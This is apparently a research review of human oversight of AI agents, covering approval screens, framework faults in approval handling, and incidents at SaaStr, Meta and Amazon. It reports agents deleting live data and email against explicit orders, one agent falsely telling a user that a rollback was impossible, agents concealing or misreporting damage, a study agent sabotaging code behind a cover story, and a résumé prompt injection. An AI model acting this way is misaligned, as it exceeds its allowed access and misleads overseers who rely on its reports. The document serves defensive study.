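Some reviewers have to judge a whole piece of work instead of a single request. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, using an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the initial study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

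The next study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, though they took longer with the checklist. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is a poor test because a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong number.

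Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then linked the checklist to the agent's log and screenshots, and compared this display with the usual one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| Result | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

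The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the plausible range for the time saving includes zero, and the range for the increase in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many of them redid the task, which may have made the two displays look more alike than they would in everyday use.

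The new display may have raised false confidence because it repeated the agent's own claims. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. The statements on Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen instead came from a separate record of what the agent had done, and all were correct. Volunteers who used that screen judged their own accuracy slightly better than those who used the log. These differences suggest that a short summary helps when it comes from a reliable record but can mislead when it comes from the agent. Nobody has tested this directly, and Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

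More checking does not help if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. The finance manager could spend five minutes comparing an invoice with its order and still miss a fraud that only the supplier's bank history would reveal. Her response times can show that she is not reading at all, but not whether she is reading the right records.

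### Reviewers who do not expect an attack

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew that their job was to approve or deny requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, created a situation closer to ordinary work. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, and an agent they had compromised, but did not present the tasks as a security test. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made the agent recommend the wrong applicant.

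Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Three-quarters had felt confident that they could recognise the risks of AI. Technical experts were often easier to deceive than others. Li and colleagues think this is because the experts trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. The 8.6% is not directly comparable with the results for approval screens, because the participants were delegating work and nobody had asked them to judge a particular action. It is a better guide to what happens when a company gives its staff a general instruction to monitor an agent.

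Longer sessions with skilled people have given similar results. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 participants worked with an AI agent on a programming task for about five hours while the agent tried to sabotage the code. The paper reports that 94% of developers did not detect the sabotage. Participants' comments suggest that they reviewed little of the code, trusted the agent too much and found its cover story plausible. In one condition, a safety monitor warned participants, but 56% still accepted the malicious code.

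Human oversight can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites that use deceptive designs to steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Agents often failed to recognise these designs, and sometimes recognised them but continued the task anyway. Human oversight helped to avoid the traps, but it also narrowed the overseer's attention and took mental effort.

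### What software practitioners report doing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some overlap between these answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read none of the code, tested that it ran and shipped it.

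The respondents described their own habits, and they are probably less careful than they reported. Some came from the researchers' contacts and social media, so the group may have stronger views on agents than most programmers. The survey supports the assumption in Turan's model that reviewers become less careful with repetition, but it does not measure how quickly this happens.

About 77% of practitioners check more carefully when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Some consider whether they could undo the action, and one interviewee relied on backups for this reason. This is encouraging for a company that asks for approval only before commitments, because people already seem to review these more carefully.

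*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those cases, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval request did not make the action's effect clear. The reports show that unclear requests cause problems outside the laboratory, but not how often reviews fail, because they cover only problems that somebody chose to report.

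### What volunteers can show about trained staff

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of human oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. None of the experiments cited here observed employees approving real payments, so the 24% and 55% figures are not reliable forecasts for a company's own staff.

Unlike a volunteer, a finance manager knows the suppliers, can open other records or phone someone, and may lose her job if she is careless. But other parts of her work make errors harder to catch. The volunteers each saw six malicious requests in about 20 minutes and knew that researchers were studying their decisions. The manager would see about six bad payments among 1,200, with more waiting for review and nobody observing her. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

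Trained people can find rare problems under good conditions. In the Swedish mammography trial, two radiologists without AI found 74% of cancers, but they had practiced one narrow task extensively, and the evidence was in the image in front of them. Technical skill alone seems to help less, because the technology employees and developers in these studies often missed errors.

Comparisons between screens are likely to carry over to staff better than the exact rates. A trained manager may miss fewer violations than a volunteer with any of the four screens, but she cannot notice that a file contains forbidden data if nothing on her screen links the file to that data. The experiments are least informative about slow changes in behavior, because twenty minutes is too short to show how she will treat the plain screen or the better one after seeing it 10,000 times.

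### What to put on the screen

The results favour a screen that shows the original instruction, the exact action and its effect, with links to the evidence. Suppose the invoice firm's agent asks to pay £4,800. The manager's screen could quote the firm's rule on changed bank accounts, give the payee and account number, and show that the money would go to an account that replaced the supplier's old one yesterday. She could follow links to the supplier's letter and the record of the clerk's phone call. If there was no call, the screen should show that the record is missing instead of leaving a blank.

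These facts should come from the firm's own systems. Hossain and colleagues use a program that records each action and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. In a separate test, the program detected 107 of 120 harmful steps. It found 86% of the cumulative violations, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. If the program misses a connection, the action will look safe to the manager, so the firm needs to test the program as well as the people who rely on it.

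The same program can block actions without asking anyone. One agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 attacks with blocking off, and in six with it on. Blocking also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed, from 104 to 100 out of 120. The test used small, older models and attacks the researchers had designed themselves. It still suggests that software should enforce clear written restrictions where the firm keeps good records, and that the manager should spend her time on cases where the evidence is incomplete.

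Li and colleagues found that a warning works best if it interrupts the task and is quick to verify. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing reviewers whether the company can undo an action. They also recommend letting reviewers either refuse a single action or rule out the whole approach, because an agent that cannot use one route will often look for another.

Before people choose an "ask" rule, Yan suggests showing them which actions it would send back to them. The software could also propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

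## Whether an approval controls what the agent then does

Even if the finance manager makes the right decision about an invoice, that decision still has to reach the program that pays it. In 2026, several research teams tested this step in widely used software. They found that some approved actions never happened and some rejected actions went ahead.

### Two duties of a stopping point

A stopping point must block the actions a reviewer rejects and ensure that the ones she approves are carried out. Failure to carry out an approved action can do damage, though this is easy to overlook because a missing action looks harmless. Suppose the invoice firm has entered the same £4,800 bill twice, and the agent asks to cancel one of the payments. If the manager approves and the cancellation never happens, the firm pays twice.

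*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran each case twice from the same starting records, approving the action in one run and rejecting it in the other. Both runs were needed because an agent that never acts would pass every rejection test, and one that always acts would pass every approval test. The study checked the records for changes instead of trusting the agent's report. Taking a rejected action counted as a failure even if the agent later reversed it. The agent had to complete an approved action within a set number of turns, as long as the action was still possible and any conditions on the approval still held.

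The audit covers the model, the framework and the workflow. The model chooses the next action. The framework is ready-made software that runs the model, calls its tools and pauses for approval. The workflow is the sequence of steps that a company builds for itself.

### Models that ask again

Deng and colleagues tested the models on 100 customer service tasks from a simulated online shop, such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. When the tasks were approved, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. No model carried out a rejected action in 100 runs each, but with so few runs, a model's true failure rate on rejections could still plausibly be as high as 3.7%.

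Most of the seven incomplete tasks involved a model asking for approval it already had. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled an order and then asked again about a second cancellation the customer had already approved. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. Asking again was reasonable in at least one case, because the model had found a price difference it needed to tell the customer about.

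Restating the exact approved action in the instructions raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of 30 tasks. The whole gain came from three of those tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same wording helped on two tasks and hurt on three. It would be reasonable for a firm to try this wording, but not to rely on it.

### Frameworks that lose an approval

The framework CrewAI failed to carry out far more approved actions. In version 1.15.37, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran, although none of the 672 rejected actions ran either. The failures occurred when a task paused at a point where parallel branches meet or where the software chooses the next branch. CrewAI saved the approval and the business records, but after the pause its list of remaining work no longer included the approved step. When Deng and colleagues restored the missing information in a copy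 of the software, all 672 approved actions ran.

The runs repeated 42 tasks under conditions chosen to expose such faults, so a company using CrewAI should not expect to lose half of its approvals. But this version handled every rejection correctly, so a test of rejections alone would have missed the problem.

Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) dates version 1.15.37 to 7 November 2026. Version 1.15.41, released five days later, keeps "earlier step outputs across a human-feedback resume". This probably fixes a different fault, because the earlier outputs in the audit were intact and only the instruction to run the approved step was missing. No release note up to version 1.15.45, dated 24 November, mentions the fault that Deng and colleagues found, so a company using a later version should test for it.

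Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), version 2.14.0, lost approvals in a different way. The agent proposed two order cancellations at once, and the user approved both in one combined reply. In each of the three tasks, with each of the three models, only one cancellation went through. Both went through when the user answered one request at a time or sent two separate replies. The fault therefore lies in how the framework handles combined replies, and an "approve all" button at the invoice firm could trigger it. In its documentation, Google labels the confirmation feature experimental and says each reply should include the identifier of the request it answers.

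### Approvals that outlive their conditions

The framework Agno, version 3.1.12, carried out an approved action after the condition for approval had stopped being met. In the test, the user approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment left too little in the account to make the transfer and keep the reserve. Agno still made the transfer in all four such cases with each of the three models. It had saved the approved transfer and ran it on resuming, without checking the condition again.

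A similar fault appeared when the user withdrew one transfer and approved another. Agno made the old transfer before the model had processed the new message. Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for two of the models, but the old transfer went through in four cases with every model.

If the invoice firm's manager writes "approve, as long as £20,000 stays in the account for wages", the firm should turn her condition into a rule that software checks just before payment. If she writes "cancel that", the software should also delete the stored approval.

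### Actions that slip past a pause

Deng and colleagues also replayed the models' proposals in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and neither framework lost an approved action. However, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports another fault in both. Khan, an independent researcher, tested six frameworks with small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework.

In five of the six frameworks, a pause for approval stopped only one branch of the work. Suppose the invoice agent proposes, in the same step, to change a supplier's bank account and to email the supplier that the change is complete. The framework holds the account change for the manager but may send the email while she is still reading. If she rejects the change, the supplier has already received a false message. The five were LangGraph 1.2.7, LangGraph for JavaScript 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23,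 Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 and OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7. The sixth, CrewAI 1.15.1, offered review only after a step had run.

None of the frameworks formally guarantees that a pause will hold everything, though Khan argues that their documentation gives that impression. The fault also depends on the model's plan. An action leaked during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models, including every run in which the model proposed the two actions together. On more ordinary customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and nothing leaked. A firm might therefore use such a framework for months before the fault appeared.

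LangGraph can also run an action twice, because it restarts a paused step from the beginning. If a step sends a payment and then pauses to ask about something else, the payment can go out again when the step resumes. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so developers can avoid a repeated payment by putting the pause before it.

### Workflows that ignore the answer

Companies can also introduce faults when they connect the steps. People use n8n to build automated workflows from blocks, and many publish theirs for others to copy. Deng and colleagues selected 100 public workflows with approval steps and ran them in n8n 2.43.5, replacing outside services with stand-ins. They could compare approval with rejection in 59 workflows, and in four of these (6.8%) the action went ahead after someone chose "Reject".

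Three of the four workflows waited for a reply and then continued, whether it was an approval or a rejection. One sent a response to a customer, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow had a separate path for rejections, but that path wrote "Approved" into the record. Changing this word to "Pending" fixed it. The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the share of all public workflows with such faults could be quite different.

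Software can catch some faulty designs before anyone runs them. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a check that takes a map of a workflow, removes every human step and looks for any route that still reaches a sensitive tool. If it finds one, the agent can act without asking anybody. This is worth doing, but all four faulty n8n workflows passed a check for the presence of an approval step, because each had the step but didn't use its result.

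### Guarded commits

A programmer who approves a change to shared code and merges it herself does both with her own login. With an agent, a manager may click "Approve" on one system while the agent holds the credential on another, so the agent can act without the manager's approval or do something other than what she approved.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tie an approval to the action that follows. Only a small trusted program, the adapter, holds the credential for the irreversible action, much like the executor in Jing's design. The adapter acts only if it finds an approval record that matches the pending action.

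The record includes who approved what, on what evidence and under which rules. It also includes the reviewer's authority, the time of the decision and the version of the software that displayed the evidence, so an auditor can later reconstruct what the reviewer saw. The system keeps these records in a ledger that allows additions but no changes.

Ordinary approval features store less. CrewAI, for example, saves the work shown to the reviewer, their comments, the outcome, the time, the name of the step and any extra data the developer supplies. The saved record has no dedicated field for the reviewer's identity or the version of the rules. Developers could add both as extra data, but they aren't required to.

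The record identifies the approved item by a *hash*, a short code calculated from the item's contents. Changing a single digit of the payment changes its hash.

### One invoice through four conditions

Suppose the manager approves a £4,800 payment for invoice 2217 to an account ending in 4417. The adapter pays only if four conditions hold.

The payment must have passed the stopping point its path requires. The firm's plan might send ordinary invoices to a clerk and invoices with recently changed bank details to the manager. If this supplier's details changed last week, a clerk's approval is not enough. The adapter checks a record of the steps the payment went through. The workflow software produces this record because the firm could not trust the agent to report its own path.

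The decision must also be made under the version of the rules that was in force when work on the payment began. The system records that version, say version 7, at the start, along with the state of the ledger. If the manager decides under version 8, the adapter refuses the payment because the versions do not match. But a payment that was both started and approved under version 7 can still go out after the firm adopts version 8. A firm that tightens its rules in response to a fraud should therefore also cancel the payments already in progress.

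The payment must be exactly the one the manager approved. If someone changes the account on it to one ending in 9052 after she approves it, the hash no longer matches and the adapter blocks the payment. If she edits the payment herself, the record stores the original, her edit and the resulting payment, and the adapter accepts only the resulting payment.

This condition protects the firm only if the approved item contains the account number. If the item is only "pay supplier 83 £4,800" and another program looks up the account later, a thief can change the supplier file after the approval. The item's hash will still match, so the money will go to the thief.

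Finally, the firm may receive the same £900 cleaning bill every month and want to reuse an earlier approval. It can do so only if the rules have not changed, the relevant evidence matches exactly and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. Each reuse creates a new record that points to the original decision. That record cannot be the basis for another reuse, so the firm can always trace a payment to a decision by a person or to an automatic rule it has authorised.

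The firm has to decide which evidence must match for an approval to apply. If it compares only the supplier's name and the amount, an approval from March could cover an April payment to a different account. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore compare everything relevant to the decision and send the case to a person if anything differs.

A valid approval record does not guarantee that the payment arrives. If the bank does not respond, the adapter retries with an identifier derived from the record, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. This prevents a double payment only if the bank's system supports such identifiers.

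### When circumstances change after approval

If the four conditions hold, the payment is the one the manager approved, but circumstances may have changed since the approval. Suppose the supplier closes its old account that afternoon and a clerk correctly updates the supplier file. The approved payment still contains the old account number, so its hash matches and the adapter sends the money to the closed account. The unmet reserve condition in Agno could cause the same problem. The firm also needs to check the payment against its current records immediately before sending it.

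*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that includes such a check. It ties each approval to the current state of the task, gives it an expiry time and allows only one use. In the paper's example, someone blocks a supplier after the firm has approved its invoice, and the approval stops working.

Requests that each pass a spending check can still exceed the limit together. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 credits when two requests pass the check at the same time and raise the total to 11, which is over the limit. A slow human review makes this more likely, because other spending can go through while the manager is deciding. The software should check the limit again when she answers, or set the money aside when the agent makes the request.

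Even a last-minute check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows this happening with real agents. One agent read a file and asked for approval to change it. While it waited, a second agent changed the same file. When the approval arrived, the first agent overwrote the newer version with its older one. The software had checked the agent's identity, the file's location, the kind of action and the version of the permissions, but not the version of the file. The remedy is to compare the file's version and write the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

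If a firm cancelled an approval whenever the supplier's record changed, even a new phone number would block the payment. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) distinguish between checking a record's version and checking the facts that decide whether an action is safe. For an invoice, these facts might be the account number, whether the firm has blocked the supplier, and the money available. Checking only these facts avoids many needless refusals, but it is safe only if the firm has listed every fact that matters.

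An action can also do more than the manager approved. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the approved change marks an invoice as paid, but the database also sends a notification automatically. Like Caper, EffectMatch tries out the change before saving it, but it keeps the result only if everything that changed matches what the firm approved. On 206 public business tasks, it kept all the correct changes and stopped every incorrect one the researchers tried. If the bank's reply to a payment goes missing, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and stops related work from continuing automatically.

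### Evidence for guarded commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues have tested parts of their design, but not in a working company. They generated 999 artificial workflow plans, some sound and others with an approval step that was missing entirely, missing from some paths or of the wrong kind. Their checker classified all 999 correctly. Since the researchers created the plans and the faults themselves, this mainly shows that the checker does what they intended.

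The researchers also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the item itself, recalculating its hash gave the same result. The records are therefore practical to create, but nobody used them to stop a live action. The public data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers had to invent it for their tests.

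The same data show what might happen if companies reused earlier decisions whenever the evidence matched.

| Work under review | Past decisions | Reviews avoided through reuse | All decisions that would differ from the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translated articles | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reusing earlier decisions saved almost no work in code review, where the same case rarely came up twice. In translation, about a third of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. Some of these differences may be a matter of taste, since two good translators can edit the same sentence differently. But a matching record does not guarantee that a person would decide the same way again.

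Adding a rule that skipped review for short, apparently low-risk translations raised the share of avoided reviews to 25.0%. In about 63% of the additional cases, the automatic decision differed from the person's. The ledger let the researchers trace the extra disagreements to this rule, and a similar record could help a firm find out why its bad payments had increased.

Bindschaedler and colleagues looked at products including GitHub's branch protection and the permission systems in Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor, and found that none met all four conditions as supplied. They did not compare their design with an approval system already in use at a company. Their design handles only one approver at each stopping point, so a firm that wants two signatures on large payments would have to extend it. It also assumes that the trusted software behaves as intended and that the agent cannot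 access the credential. Many coding agents can access the user's credentials, which would let them bypass the adapter.

Khan's SoundGate offers somewhat more practical evidence for the general approach. It is a separate program that every action must pass through, and it holds all actions during a pause and recognises repeated ones. It blocked every fault measured in the six frameworks and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. It too gives no protection if the agent can reach the bank by another route.

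### Tests a firm can run

The invoice firm can test its stopping points in a copy of its payment system connected to a simulated bank. After each trial, someone should inspect the bank's transactions, the supplier file and any outgoing messages, not just the agent's report.

| Trial | What the final records should show |
|---|---|
| Approve a payment, then reset the records and reject it | One payment in the first run, none in the second |
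| Approve two payments in one reply | Both payments |
| Approve one of two payments and reject the other | Only the approved payment |
| Restart the software while a request is waiting, then approve it | One payment |
| Change the account number after approval | No payment, and a new request |
| Break a condition of the approval before payment | No payment |
| Withdraw an approval before payment | No payment |
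| Use the same approval twice | One payment |
| Block the bank's reply after it has paid | One payment, and an alert |
| Have the agent contact the bank directly | A refusal from the bank |

Many of these faults appear whenever the conditions for them are met, so a few trials of each kind would expose them. Others depend on timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that after someone had stopped an agent, clicking "Allow" on a request still on the screen ran the step anyway. It recommends trying to stop an agent at every stage of its work, including while it waits for approval, and repeating the most timing-sensitive trials 30 times. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent runs.

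When a trial fails, the firm can find the cause by comparing the manager's decision, the action the model requested, the action the framework sent and the change in the records. If the model never requested an approved payment, the problem is probably in the model or its instructions. If the model requested the payment but the framework never sent it, the framework lost the request. If the payment went out after a rejection, the firm should check whether the workflow uses the manager's decision. Deng and colleagues provide tools that check n8n workflows for this last fault.

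The firm should automate these trials and run them after every software update. CrewAI's release notes list seven new versions in the 17 days after the audited version, too many to retest by hand.

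## What failed when agents caused damage at companies

Khan, and Deng and colleagues, found faults in test systems, where a lost approval harms nobody. Other gaps became known only after an agent, or an engineer using an AI tool, had damaged live data or a live service. The best documented cases involve the business community SaaStr, a safety researcher at Meta, and Amazon. Those involved have described the cases publicly, though Amazon disputes much of what newspapers reported.

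### SaaStr's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app for its members with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from a user's instructions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. He repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. These orders were only text for the model to read, and SaaStr says it was impossible to enforce a freeze on Replit.

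heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit at the time used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. Lemkin had never imagined that the test database and the live one were the same. An agent that builds an app has to change test data, so it was reasonable to let it change the database. That permission became dangerous because the same database held real customers' records.

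The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that the rollback did work. He still lost around 100 hours of work, according to heise online, and Replit was to compensate him. If he had believed the agent, SaaStr might have lost the records for good.

The shared database is a much better established cause than the agent's own explanation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted live data and said this should never be possible. News reports often repeat the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but a model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other answer, and this agent was wrong about the backups.

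Within days Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones automatically. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can currently read a copy of the live database but cannot change the original. Changes it makes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags any that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. The user now acts as the checker for changes the agent makes.

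The user can still lose data at that point. If the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm the rename when Replit asks, the live database drops that column's data. Replit also warns that some older apps may still share one database. It keeps a removed live database for seven days so that support staff can restore it.

### A safety researcher's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to help tidy her email. OpenClaw is an open-source program, which she ran on a computer and could message from her phone. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

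The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation because the model can take in only so much text. The shortened version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting old email in bulk.

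At 6:00 pm Yue sent a message asking what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent's commands kept running. She then ran to the computer to stop it.

OpenClaw had a stop command outside the model. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" would have triggered it, but none of her messages was just that word. A release from the same days, *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The change is probably connected to her case, although the release notes do not mention her. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases listed in the notes. The software still requires a close match, so the command can fail when people in a hurry do not remember the right words.

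It is hard to measure how much Yue lost. She may have recovered some of the email, since the visible commands moved it to the trash, and she did not say in the quoted posts how many messages she lost or whether the inbox was for work. But a company could easily make the same mistakes. The agent was able to delete email although its task was only to read it and make suggestions. With a read-only credential, it could have done everything Yue asked without being able to delete anything.

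*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had used the agent successfully for weeks, but only on an inbox small enough for the agent to remember the instruction. Similarly, if the invoice firm's agent always asked before paying during a trial with ten invoices, the firm would learn little about whether it would still ask before paying the 350th invoice of the day.

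Yan also concludes from the case that a person who steps in after an agent has started may be too late. Yue was on the loop and noticed the problem quickly, but she could control the agent remotely only by sending it messages. The finance manager would be better off with a button that cancels the agent's credential, because it would work however the agent responded to her messages.

### Amazon's outages

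In a report summarised by The Decoder, the Financial Times said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had deleted and recreated a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, causing a 13-hour outage in December 2025. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers did not need that approval here, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

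Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers understand their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the outage. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon does not say in its account whether the engineer approved the deletion.

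The newspaper described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Because the accounts conflict, only the December outage is a reliable example.

The two versions of that outage differ on whether AI was to blame, but they are fairly close on the controls. An engineer had too much access, and AWS has since required a second person's review for access to live systems. Amazon is probably right that an engineer could have caused the outage without AI. But an agent that uses an engineer's permissions also inherits any mistake in them, and can act on it before anyone else looks.

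Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* reports four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage in which customers could not see prices, open their accounts or check out. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools directly, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. If so, a review of AI-written code might not have caught the problem.

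The reports also differ on what Amazon did next. Fortune (2026) cites an internal email in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell said part of a weekly meeting would cover new safeguards, reportedly including senior engineers' approval of AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon said it was inaccurate to suggest that every such change now needs a senior engineer's approval. The peer review at AWS is better established because Amazon itself announced it.

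A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would require someone to know which changes an AI helped with, and it would take up senior engineers' limited time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer was already handling about twice as many changes as before.

Amazon responded by blaming a user. Ahmed reports that the researcher Kate Crawford, at a trade fair less than two weeks after Yue's posts, criticised the opposite response, in which a company blames the algorithm, as "accountability laundering". Either explanation is incomplete unless the company also finds out who set up the access and why nobody noticed that it was too wide. Amazon appears to have looked into at least part of this, since it changed its access rules.

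### The cases compared

| Case | Access | Check before the damage | Loss | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Agent could change the live database, which was also the test database | Written freeze and order to ask first, with nothing to enforce them | About 2,400 records, later recovered, and around 100 hours of work | Separate databases; agent can only read live data |
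| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Tool reportedly had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad | No second person's approval required | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Agent could delete email | Written order to wait, lost in compaction | Unknown number of emails | OpenClaw recognises more stop phrases, probably in response |
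| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours | More review of some AI-assisted changes, though Amazon disputes the reported rule |

An agent can only do damage that its access allows, so the agents in the clearer cases necessarily had enough access to cause harm. This alone does not show that limits on access matter more than review. A better test is whether each agent could have done its job with less access. Replit's agent could have built the app with a separate test database, and OpenClaw could have suggested deletions with read-only access. Amazon itself says the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. In these three cases, narrower access would probably have prevented the damage without hindering the work much.

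A stopping point enforced by software would probably have helped too. Lemkin and Yue had both said plainly that they wanted no changes, so they would almost certainly have refused a request to delete everything. The cases are good evidence against relying on written instructions alone, but because the agents acted without asking, they provide little evidence about how often people notice a bad request.

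### What 290 reports of file damage can show

Well-known cases may be unusual, so it helps to compare them with a larger collection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gathered 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers post problems with software. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

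The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as descriptions of a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. To find the causes, they analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

| Cause | Reports in which it played a part |
|---|---|
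| The model, for example by taking a wrong action or not following an instruction | 168 |
| The software around the model, for example through rules that were too loose or too rigid | 218 |
| The user's review | 105 |

The numbers add up to more than 290 because many reports had several causes. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, as happened at SaaStr, and in 28 the instruction dropped out of the conversation, as happened to Yue. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second, because the instruction is no longer in the conversation.

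In 80 of the 105 reports that involved the user's review, the user had switched on automatic approval, so those cases do not show careful reviewers making mistakes. One user of the coding tool Cursor had a sensible reason to turn off its deletion protection, which was to let the agent remove duplicate files. But the user left the protection off for the work that followed, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

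The agents usually failed to report the damage they caused. In cases where a report described the agent's reaction, 68% of the time the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% of the time it gave a false account. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss. A company should therefore use its own records to detect damage and test its backups itself, rather than rely on what the agent reports about either.

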